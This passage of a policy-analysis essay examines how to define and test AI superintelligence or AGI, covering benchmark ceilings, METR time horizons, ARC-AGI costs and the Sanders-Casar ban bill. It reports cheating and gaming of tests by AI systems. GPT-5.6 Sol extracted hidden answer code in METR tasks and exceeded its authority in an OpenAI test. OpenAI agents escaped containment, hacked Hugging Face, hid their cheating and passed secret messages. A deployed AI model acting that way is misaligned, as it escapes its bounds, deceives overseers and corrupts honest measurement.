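Many tasks, like noughts and crosses, limit how far a system can outperform people. If people succeed at a task with probability h, a system's success rate can exceed theirs by at most 1 − h. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, ARC Prize's original test, scored 97% and 98%. If "significantly" meant a lead of at least five percentage points, no system could significantly outperform either of them on those puzzles.

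This ceiling puts "significantly" in conflict with "essentially all" in the petition's wording. Suppose a list has 1,000 cognitive tasks, and people do 200 of them almost perfectly, such as recognising a friend's face or understanding a simple sentence. Even a flawless system could significantly outperform people on only 800 tasks, or 80%, which falls short of "essentially all". The more strictly a court read "significantly", the more tasks would be out of reach. Comparing the system with the best human at each task would also put more tasks out of reach, because the best human is closer to perfect than the average one.

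The institute's press release drops "significantly", which helps with tasks that people do almost perfectly but not with those they do perfectly. Sanders and Casar's summary avoids the problem because it only requires a system to match people. Another solution is to measure something with no limit, or with a limit further from human performance, such as the time or the number of steps a task takes.

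People can solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, so finishing the games can't show that a system is better than people, but the number of actions it uses can. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level, on average, than the human median. That median leaves out players who failed the level, so it is probably harder to beat than the typical player's performance.

This solution changes what "outperform" means. A machine that recognises faces exactly as accurately as people do, but in a thousandth of the time, would now count as significantly outperforming them. Some people would accept that, and others would reply that the machine is only faster, and no better at recognising faces.

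### How often the system must succeed

The required success rate matters most for long tasks, where AI systems fail more often. To estimate how long a task an AI system can complete, METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the system on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the system's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The system's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success, and its 80% time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 80%.

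A time horizon therefore measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI works. According to METR, when AI agents succeed at a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon, quoted by the forum user tdko, was 25 minutes. METR's curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of human time, so these two figures determine the rest of it. If t(p) is the horizon at success rate p, then:

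t(p) = t(0.5) × (t(0.8) ÷ t(0.5))^(log(p ÷ (1 − p)) ÷ log 4)

| Success rate required | GPT-5's time horizon |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 95% | about 4 minutes, by the formula |
| 99% | about 30 seconds, by the formula |

The last two rows are rough. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result. The curve may also have the wrong shape. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

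A system's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If outperforming means succeeding more often than a person who sometimes fails, GPT-5 could have outperformed that person on many of these tasks.

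A two-hour horizon does not show that a system outperforms professionals at two-hour tasks. METR usually calculates the human time from successful attempts only, so the comparison leaves out how often professionals fail. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, because METR's times understate how hard the tasks are for people. The pace of improvement hardly changed, with the horizons' doubling time moving by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

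### The latest horizons

In METR's most recent update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also say that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

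At that pace, AI would reach a given task length about nine months later at 80% success than at 50%, if GPT-5's ratio between the two horizons still holds. At 99%, it would take well over two years longer than at 50%, so a task length such as "a week" means little without a success rate.

The estimates for long tasks are also very uncertain. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task set from before the November update. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She says the interval is wide because there were too few very long tasks and the model had almost mastered the test.

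Even the word "success" can be disputed. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of its 50% horizon depends on how METR treats these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
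| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Its usual rule makes sense for predicting whether a model can do honest work, because an employer wants a working program, not a stolen answer key. But a system that breaks into its examiners' files has also shown an ability, and people who worry about dangerous AI might care more about that than about the original task. The model's tendencies could change quickly in any case. In an OpenAI test of whether models exceed their authority when given hard or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

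Tidy test tasks may also make AI look more reliable than it is in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The estimate is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies real horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes respectively. The exact ratios deserve little weight, because the 26.7 hours was extrapolated from an index of other test scores, not measured directly. But METR accepts that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that agents do worse on messier tasks.

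### The $4,560 puzzle

A system can also outperform people by using far more resources than they do. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that a preview of its o3 model had scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles on which earlier language models had done poorly. GPT-4o had scored 5% that year. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports two runs on the same 100 puzzles, with different numbers of attempts.

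| | 6 attempts per puzzle | 1,024 attempts per puzzle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Cost per puzzle | about $27 | $4,560 |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle, so the high-scoring run cost around 900 times as much per puzzle as a person. Commentators often put the run's cost at about $3,000 per puzzle. OpenAI hadn't set a price for the preview, so ARC Prize estimated the cost from the prices of related models and revised its estimate twice in 2025, although the computation itself hadn't changed.

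With the extra attempts, o3 cost about 170 times as much to run and scored only 12 percentage points higher. If the attempts had been independent and o3 could always recognise a right answer, even a 1% chance of success per attempt would have made success nearly certain after 1,024 attempts. Evidently, either the attempts tended to fail on the same puzzles or o3 couldn't always tell which answer was right. People also gain from pooling their attempts. The two who scored 97% and 98% on other ARC-AGI-1 puzzles together solved all of them.

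o3's place on ARC Prize's public leaderboard in 2024 depended on how much the run cost. ARC Prize limited entries to $10,000, so a $2,680 run took first place and a $456,000 run of the same system did not qualify. ARC Prize described o3 as arguably approaching human level on these puzzles but not yet economical, and said it was not AGI. It also noted that OpenAI had trained this version on most of the public training puzzles.

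Newer systems have faced harder tests, so their costs are difficult to compare with o3's. In the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2, the best entry scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle, which made it far cheaper than a person but much less accurate. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra's score depended on the software that connected it to the games. With ARC Prize's standard software, its best score was 62.7%, at a total cost of $26,098. With software that preserved its private reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9% for $18,817.

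More reasoning sometimes lowered the cost. With the standard software, Astra cost $38,166 and scored 17.5% at its "low" reasoning setting, but cost about a third less and scored 62.7% at the highest one, perhaps because it wasted fewer moves. A system's cost at a given task can therefore vary with its reasoning setting, and the setting with the least reasoning isn't necessarily the cheapest.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* carries a note that it shows only systems costing less than $10,000 to run. Applied literally, this limit would exclude all twelve Astra runs that ARC Prize reported, the cheapest of which cost $17,332.

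The cost of human performance also depends on what is counted. ARC Prize paid players of ARC-AGI-3 $115 for a 90-minute session, or about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each game completed. ARC Prize points out that most of this pays for people's time. If we count only the electricity needed to match the energy their brains use, a game costs about 0.067 cents, roughly 19,000 times less than the $12.78. An employer has to pay the wage, but a comparison of how efficiently brains and computers think would use the energy.

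### A cost condition is in effect a date

A definition could require AI to outperform people at no greater cost. Because AI is rapidly getting cheaper, this would usually delay the verdict on a system without changing it. If running the system costs g times as much as paying a person, and its cost falls by a factor of r each year, it becomes as cheap as the person after this many years:

log g ÷ log r

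Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year, because a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power each year and more efficient methods cut the computing needed by a factor of about three. Customer prices have fallen faster, by a factor of 5 to 13 a year, but competition between suppliers explains part of this, so the faster decline might not last.

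| Cost of o3 compared with a $5 human | At a fourfold fall each year | At a tenfold fall each year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.4 times ($27) | 1.2 years, early 2026 | 0.7 years, autumn 2025 |
| 600 times ($3,000) | 4.6 years, mid-2029 | 2.8 years, autumn 2027 |
| 912 times ($4,560) | 4.9 years, late 2029 | 3.0 years, end of 2027 |

Correcting the figure from $3,000 to $4,560 adds less than four months, even at the slower rate. The choice between the two rates matters much more. Someone who thought in 2024 that o3's score shouldn't count because of its cost was in effect saying that it shouldn't count until about 2028 or 2029.

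If costs fell by a factor of four each year, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. These are only projections, and Genewein and colleagues mention that newer AI might need much more computing power, which would keep the most advanced work expensive. However, a law with a cost condition could start to apply to an existing system because someone else built a chip that made it cheaper to run.

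### Speed and copies

Suppose an AI is exactly as good as a leading expert in every field, but works a hundred times faster and runs as a million copies. Together, the copies do 100 million years of expert work every year. No human organisation could keep up, but an expert with more time could do anything that a single copy can. People disagree about whether this is superintelligence.

In his 2014 book, Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is made up of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, perhaps as far above us as we are above chimpanzees. The imagined system is clearly a speed superintelligence and probably a collective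 one, but not a quality one.

Bostrom also argues that any of these forms could eventually develop the technology to create the others. For example, a million fast experts could put the equivalent of centuries of human work into designing a better AI. If he is right, a system without the quality form might soon gain it, and a law that applied only from that point could have little time to take effect.

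Keep the Future Human likewise allows superintelligence to surpass people in "generality, quality, speed, and/or other measures", so speed alone could be enough. But in its example of the bare minimum, each AI is much more capable than the top human expert, as well as running at 100 times human speed.

Genewein and colleagues require both quality and speed. Their superintelligence must be about ten times faster than people, so it would have about a year to outdo what their huge group of experts could do in ten years. A system that solved problems no such group could solve, but took five years on each, would fail only because it was too slow. Few people would deny that it was superintelligent, so the speed requirement seems too strict when applied on its own.

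The imagined system might pass their test easily, depending on the work. If the million fast copies can divide the work perfectly, they need under 18 hours to match ten years of labour by 20,000 experts. If each step depends on the one before, only the speed of a single copy matters, and ten years of work would take about five weeks.

METR makes the same distinction when it decides how long a task is. It counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people, or many copies of an AI, could share them out. Repairing a complicated program, where each fix reveals a new fault, can be a long task.

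Waiting also limits what speed can do. If a share w of a project consists of waiting for experiments, building work or other people, and the AI does everything else s times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of:

1 ÷ (w + (1 − w) ÷ s)

If a tenth of a project's time is spent waiting, thinking a hundred times faster makes the project only 9.2 times faster. Even an infinitely fast AI could make it only ten times faster. The imagined system would narrowly miss the tenfold requirement on such projects, although it might pass comfortably in mathematics, where there is nothing to wait for.

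The main argument against calling it superintelligent is that a large amount of ordinary thinking is not the same as better thinking. A million good chess players who voted on each move would probably still lose to the best chess program. Because copies share the same blind spots, a million of them could be much less useful than a million different experts.

But definitions usually depend on whether a system outperforms people, not on whether it thinks better. The imagined system outperforms every company in the world if the measure is a year's output of almost any work it can divide among its copies, but it only ties with the leading expert if the measure is the best single answer from one copy with unlimited time. Neither the petition nor OpenAI's Charter specifies which comparison to make. Under Sanders and Casar's summary, the choice doesn't matter in this case because matching people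 is enough.

For anyone worried about control, I think this system is closer to superintelligence than to an ordinary expert.

The system's operators could read only a tiny fraction of what it wrote, even though an expert could understand any given page. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the growth of the past decade continued for another decade, then for each copy that computers can run today, they could run more copies than there are people, so the numbers in the example aren't fanciful.

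### Whether cost belongs in the definition

Cost belongs in any definition meant to predict economic effects. Despite o3's high score, no employer would have replaced workers with it when it cost $4,560 to solve a puzzle that a person would solve for $5. This is presumably why the 2023 survey of AI researchers asked when machines would do tasks both better and more cheaply than workers. A definition based only on quality can also miss large effects. A translation program that is slightly worse than professional translators but costs a thousandth as much could take most of their work.

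The argument is weaker for a definition meant to prevent catastrophes. If a system designed a dangerous virus or found a way into a country's power grid, one success might be enough, and whoever paid for the run could copy the result for almost nothing. The expensive o3 run cost $456,000 for all 100 puzzles, which many companies and every large government could afford. Requiring a high success rate would also be a mistake here, because an attacker who can check the results can try a thousand times and keep the one that works.

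A cost condition would also let a developer lawfully build a system while it was expensive to run. The system would still exist when the running cost fell, and by then other people might have copies of it.

Ignoring cost altogether doesn't work either. A program that tries every possible string of symbols and checks whether each is a valid proof will eventually prove any provable statement. With unlimited time and computing power it would outperform every mathematician, but in practice it would find almost nothing of interest even in billions of years. The definition therefore needs some limit on resources, even if its purpose is to prevent harm. For that purpose, the limit should be what a determined company or government could spend on a single run, which may be millions of times the wage of the person who would otherwise do the task.

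## What the competing readings say about the AI systems of 2026

The same AI systems can count as superintelligent or fall far short, depending on how one reads the definition. The evidence from 2026 includes both AI results that no human had achieved and ordinary jobs at which AI still does worse than freelancers.

### What AI could and could not do by autumn 2026

AI's most striking results came in mathematics and software, and Genewein and colleagues list several. AI proved that a solution of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can become infinite within a finite time if an outside force acts on the fluid. It also produced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI published hundreds of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts at once, many of them also in Lean. In software, AI translated Bun, a program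 of about 500,000 lines, into another programming language in under two weeks. It also found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted repairs for them.

These results don't all surpass humans in the same sense. A proof of an open conjecture is something no human had achieved. A team of programmers could have translated Bun with more time, so that result is superhuman only if speed counts. The Linux flaws fall in between, since a human reviewer could presumably have found any one of them, but none had. Genewein and colleagues also describe such work as achievable only at steep cost, so a definition with a strict cost condition might exclude some of it.

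AI still did worse than people at a lot of ordinary work. In November, the best system on the Remote Labor Index completed only 41.3% of the freelance projects acceptably. Epoch AI found that none of six leading models met the standard it sets for its own employees. Forrester noted that GPT-6 Astra does not retain what it learned in a game once the run ends. There is little evidence either way for tutoring, managing people and most physical work, because the main tests don't cover them.

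### Seven readings and their verdicts

The table applies seven readings to the best systems available in late 2026. The evidence is the same throughout.

| Reading | Verdict | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matches the median adult on a broad range of tasks | Met | AI writes programs, proves theorems and translates between dozens of languages, which most adults can't do at all |
| Outperforms the median adult on most tasks that people do at a computer | Met | By February a model matched or beat professionals on 74% of GDPval tasks, and the median adult would do far worse than a professional |
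| Matches a well-educated adult in every mental faculty | Not met | GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories, and Astra still loses what it learns |
| Outperforms professionals at most paid digital work | Undetermined | The 74% on GDPval includes ties, and the best Remote Labor Index result is 41.3% |
| Outperforms the best human at each of a broad range of tasks | Undetermined | AI does so in chess, on some open mathematical problems and perhaps in finding software flaws, but it is unclear whether that is a broad range |
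| Outperforms the best human at essentially all cognitive tasks | Not met | Ordinary freelancers still do better on many projects |
| Far exceeds large groups of experts on virtually all tasks | Not met | A system that loses to one freelancer also loses to a well-run group that includes that freelancer |

The last two verdicts are the safest. Losing to a hired freelancer is enough to show that AI doesn't surpass every human at animation, so nobody needs to compare it with the world's best animator. These verdicts could be wrong only if the kinds of work in the Remote Labor Index were a negligible share of all cognitive tasks, and design, animation and music are surely more than that.

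AI meets the two easiest readings partly because the median adult has never learned most skills. If the list included only things most people can do, as in Shane Legg's minimal AGI, AI would easily beat the median adult at summarising a letter, but it might do worse at remembering last week's instructions or gradually getting better at a new job.

A definition can be hard to meet even when its human baseline is low. AI falls short of a well-educated adult if it must match that adult in *every* faculty, because the gap in its memory is enough to rule it out. This is the least certain of the three negative verdicts, since the published faculty scores stop at GPT-5 and a system with better memory could overturn it within months.

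More evidence would help with only one of the undetermined readings. If researchers agreed on a list of tasks and counted ties separately from wins, they could settle whether AI outperforms professionals at most digital work. No experiment can settle whether chess, mathematics and finding software flaws make up "a broad range", because people can agree on every score and still disagree about what the phrase means.

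### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

If Congress passed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, prison sentences could depend on which of these readings a court adopted. Sanders and Casar announced the bill with a short summary on 3 September 2026 and released the full text on 23 September. The bill is now before the Senate as S. 5493.

The test seems to have become stricter in those three weeks. In the summary, Sanders and Casar included any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill text instead refers to a system that beats human performance in *most* domains or tasks. Roll Call also described the new text as covering AI that "exceeds" human cognition, as did the Associated Press report in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t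 take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Journalists' paraphrases can be loose, and only Stan mentions "most", but all three reports agree that matching people is no longer enough.

Sanders described a higher bar than either. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* quotes his post on X on the day of the announcement, which called superintelligence "an artificial mind smarter than any human" that could operate independently beyond our control. No system of 2026 clearly meets that description. Whether any qualifies under the bill's own wordings depends on who "human" refers to.

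| Wording | Median adult | Professional | Best human at each task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Match or exceed" over "a broad range" (summary) | Covers current AI | Probably covers current AI | Undetermined |
| Beats humans in most domains or tasks (bill text, as Stan describes it) | Covers current AI, if only computer work counts | Undetermined | Doesn't cover current AI |

Current AI probably fits the summary even if "human" means a professional. GDPval covers 44 occupations, which most people would call a broad range, and the best model had matched or beaten professionals on about three-quarters of the tasks. Ties would not count if the summary said "exceed" instead of "match". If it said "most" instead of "a broad range", all the work that GDPval leaves out would also have to be considered.

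A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, however it compares with people at anything else. The rest of the bill covers the most advanced AI in general. It would immediately pause work on systems trained with at least 10^25 computing operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. After that, according to Stan, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call reports that they would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public.

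The ban on superintelligence would be permanent, and the department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone built anyway. Sanders and Casar compare the maximum sentence of 20 years in prison to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The "corporate death penalty" usually means forced dissolution. According to the summary, the penalties would also apply to attempts to violate or circumvent the rules. The United States would also seek agreements to ban superintelligence worldwide and use export controls to slow its development abroad.

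### Whether the bill covers systems already on sale

Critics object that the bill bans human-level AI, and perhaps products that people already use. The summary clearly does ban human-level AI. The later wording exempts a system that exactly matches human performance, but this makes little practical difference, because a real system is better than people at some tasks and worse at others, and so would hardly ever match them exactly.

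The summary also counts a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the relevant abilities. Changing only the connecting software raised Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score from 62.7% to 99.9%. A prosecutor could reasonably call that change an easy modification, so a poor result in a standard test might give little protection to a developer who relied on it.

The bill's list of "precursor" traits is the more serious problem, because these traits need no comparison with humans. Reason reports that the bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, and bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying (including inside a company) a system that displays even one. The traits include automating or greatly accelerating AI research and circumventing restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call also lists the capacity to "uplift" the design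 of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

Del Schlangen argues in Reason that the bill's sponsors have already conceded that it covers existing models. They wrote in a September press release that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". If both statements are true, the bill outlaws models that leading laboratories have now.

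A developer could reply that a press release shouldn't be read as strictly as a statute, and that automating "the process" of AI research means automating all of it. That leaves the alternative, to "greatly accelerate" research. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research and development. If AI accounts for more than half of a doubling, it has sped up progress by over 50%. People would disagree about whether that counts as "greatly".

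The trait of deceiving humans is harder for a developer to explain away. In July, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment. Axios reports that the agents tried to hide their cheating from their human supervisors.

The criticism is therefore largely correct. The comparison with humans might or might not cover current AI, but the list of traits very probably does. Casar has said, correctly, that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems, since a spam filter has none of the listed traits. But the critics mostly aren't worried about the systems it wouldn't pause.

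### The case for a low bar, and the bill's reception

Neither the summary nor the press release of the same day explains why "match" was originally included. The sponsors argue mainly that companies are losing control of their systems. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders describes how the OpenAI agents got onto the internet on their own and sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages, which OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover. It also quotes earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if their safeguards fell behind, and accuses all three of failing to act on those promises.

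This is a good argument for a low bar. The agents that escaped were not superintelligent on any of the demanding readings, so a ban that applied only once AI surpassed every human would not have covered them. A mistaken ban is also easier to correct than mistaken permission. If Congress bans a harmless system, it can change the law later, although people will have gone without the system in the meantime. If it permits a system that nobody can control, changing the law may not help.

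However, the same incidents suggest that human level is the wrong thing to measure. The agents were dangerous because they could hack and were willing to break rules, and neither depends on whether they write better essays than the median adult. A low threshold would include such systems, but it would also include a great many others.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, opposes the ban because it would give up the benefits of more capable AI. Its president, Daniel Castro, expects these to include faster medical research and lower costs for families. He also says that China would not stop developing advanced AI just because the United States did, and he calls many of the worst risks speculative. He doesn't discuss the bill's definition of superintelligence in his statement, and his objections would apply to almost any definition that affected the leading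 laboratories.

Gary Marcus objects to the definition, although he thinks a temporary pause may be necessary and told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) calls a permanent, unilateral ban on research into superhuman AI too broad, and the proposal "naive about the complexities in benchmarking". He worries that authoritarians could "play games with the rules". He was writing on 3 September about the looser wording, and the worry seems justified, because an official who could choose whether to compare Astra with the median adult or the best human could ban or allow it without any new tests.

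Other reactions were more favourable. Fortune reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted a more measured approach and did not endorse the ban.

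The bill has little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress. By November, Casar was talking about a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI, and he thought some Republicans might support it. Such a bill would presumably not need to compare AI with humans, but it would need to define recursive self-improvement. According to Schlangen, the present bill uses that term once without defining it.

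### Whether AGI has already arrived

On the day Sanders announced his ban, OpenAI released Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Such a system would easily match humans over a broad range of tasks, so if Astra does qualify, the ban described in the summary would cover it.

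A group of researchers made a similar claim in 2023, when they reported "sparks" of AGI in an early version of a leading model, and Forrester announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, if only barely. Marcus and Toby Walsh are among the sceptics. Genewein and colleagues list the year's most impressive AI results but still write that AGI may come within the next decade or less. They define AGI as median human performance on most cognitive tasks. Current systems would arguably meet this definition already if "median human" meant the median adult and the tasks were those people do at a computer, so Genewein and colleagues presumably have skilled people or a wider range of tasks in mind.

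J. E. Aguilera Briones, a researcher in business administration in Mexico, examined this dispute in June 2026. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* applies several families of definition to the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The wording of the claim is Aguilera Briones's own, written to represent a common line of argument from 2023 to 2025. The paper judges the claim using evidence from 2024 and 2025, and the last column of the table adds later developments.

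| What the definition counts | Verdict in the study | Later evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance on tasks | AGI, if one accepts the chosen tasks as broad enough | Stronger, since AI now wins at more tasks |
| Replacement of paid work | Undetermined without evidence that AI is replacing workers | Remote Labor Index scores have risen from 2.5% to 41.3%, but they measure ability, not replacement |
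| Position on Google DeepMind's scale of levels | Not AGI, only "Emerging" | The rating is for much older models |
| Profile across mental faculties | Not AGI, because of gaps such as long-term memory | No published scores since GPT-5 |
| Efficiency at learning new tasks | Not AGI, because the best entry in a 2025 puzzle competition scored 24% | Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of game levels |
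| Nothing, because the definition rejects any single threshold | No verdict | Not affected |

The verdict based on learning new tasks has held up least well. The study reached it because of a low score on ARC Prize's puzzles, but Astra has since done better than the median person on a harder test from the same organisation. Anyone who still cites learning as grounds for denying that Astra is AGI needs a different argument, such as that it retains nothing it learns.

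The claim sounds convincing partly because it uses a phrase associated with a harder test. *A Definition of AGI* requires a system to match "a well-educated adult" in all ten domains, whereas the claim requires only that AI outperform such an adult at "many" tasks. The easier test is legitimate, but someone who recognizes the phrase may assume that AI has passed the harder one.

People who think AGI has arrived can reply that the harder test is unreasonable, because a system that does most of what an educated adult is paid to do should not also need a human sort of memory. Aguilera Briones accepts that this reply has force, but points out that it is an argument about which definition should have authority, not further evidence about AI. Those who make it should say openly what they stand to gain, since a company may want to announce AGI when it is raising money and deny it when it is trying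 to avoid regulation.

Aguilera Briones also graded the definitions on five criteria, such as whether anyone could test them and whether they specify which humans are the baseline. No family got the top grade on all five, and definitions based on task performance, the only ones that supported the claim, got the lowest grade on four. These grades may be unreliable because one person chose the definitions, sorted them into families and scored them. Sorting them another way gave a similar result, but Aguilera Briones says this is no substitute for independent graders. The disagreement between the verdicts is more reliable because anyone can check it against the published definitions.

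The United States government uses "superintelligence" most loosely, as a new name for AI in general. President Trump said in September that he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake". An executive order of 29 September directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", and "AI" with "SI". Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. Agencies may therefore have to apply the term even to narrow systems such as spam filters, which outperform humans only at sorting email.

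## Whether an inspector could apply such a definition

Suppose a law bans AI that outperforms humans at most of 1,000 listed tasks, and an inspector must find out whether the ban covers a company's newest system. The inspector must obtain the system, choose the questions, recruit people, test them and the system under equal conditions, grade the work and combine the results. Burnell and colleagues propose much the same procedure for researchers who want to track progress towards AGI. The inspector's job is harder because the company may want its system to do badly.

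### Obtaining the system and choosing the questions

Inspectors can only test systems they know about. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), leading companies have internal systems more capable than those available to the public, so an inspector who tested only released products would miss the most capable ones. The inspector would also need suitable software around the model, because the choice of software made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC Prize's games.

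Companies' own test reports are a poor substitute for an inspection. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with a checklist for describing tests of chemical and biological knowledge. The developers gave many of the recommended details inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of the reports. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, recommends that testers state the system's version, the task, the elicitation procedure and what counted as success. A second inspector would need that information to repeat the test.

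The questions must also be new to the system. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) cites an older language model whose accuracy on one set of questions fell from 76% to below 2% when neither the question nor the answer had appeared in its training data. Burnell and colleagues warn that many of the best existing tests are fully public. But secret questions are legally awkward, because a developer who risks prison could reasonably ask to see the test beforehand. A regulator could publish a syllabus and some sample questions but not the test, as exam boards do.

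### Human baseline studies

Next, the inspector needs people to take the same test. Kevin Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed how AI researchers run and report such human baseline studies. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main failings they found. Researchers often used small samples or whoever was easy to recruit, gave people and AI different sets of questions, and didn't report how uncertain the human scores were.

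Declerck and colleagues had found similar problems in 2023, when they examined claims that AI had surpassed people at understanding language. The best systems of the time beat the human scores on six of the ten tasks in SuperGLUE, a popular set of tests. But on almost every task, the people had answered only a small sample of the questions that the systems answered. On one set of yes-or-no questions, people answered 100, or about 3% of the total, and scored 89%, while the best system scored 92.4%. With only 100 questions, the human score has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the system's lead could easily be due to chance.

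The people also worked under poor conditions. On one of the reading tests, they earned an average of $3.60 an hour, which gave them little reason to concentrate. Some of the official answers were wrong too. One passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the official answer is that it is bad to wash your hair with it. A careful reader would lose a mark on that question, while a system that had learned the quirks of the data might not.

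Researchers also calculated the human score on these tests in different ways. Some averaged individuals' scores, and others scored the majority vote. If five people each answer 80% of the questions correctly and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 94% of the time. A system that scored 90% would do better than each of them but worse than their majority vote.

Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence either that language models were superhuman or that people were still better. AI has improved a great deal since then, so their first conclusion is probably out of date for these tests, but an inspector could easily repeat the same mistakes.

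Some recent studies are more careful. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI plans and interprets research experiments, recruited 24 people with directly relevant experience. It paid each of them to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours and then gave them the same time and computing power as the AI. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. This is a good design, but a minimum of two people per task is low. The better of two experts picked at random is, on average, at the 67th percentile of experts, and one time in four both are below the median.

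*AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI can build AI agents for businesses, also had two people attempt each task. It reports that human baselines are rare in tests of this kind. The AI did worse than the stronger of the two people on most tasks, though neither people nor AI was consistently ahead. The human participants could use an AI assistant to write code. *TasteVal* also let people use AI for coding, but not for designing experiments or interpreting the results. Both rules are sensible, but they produce different human baselines.

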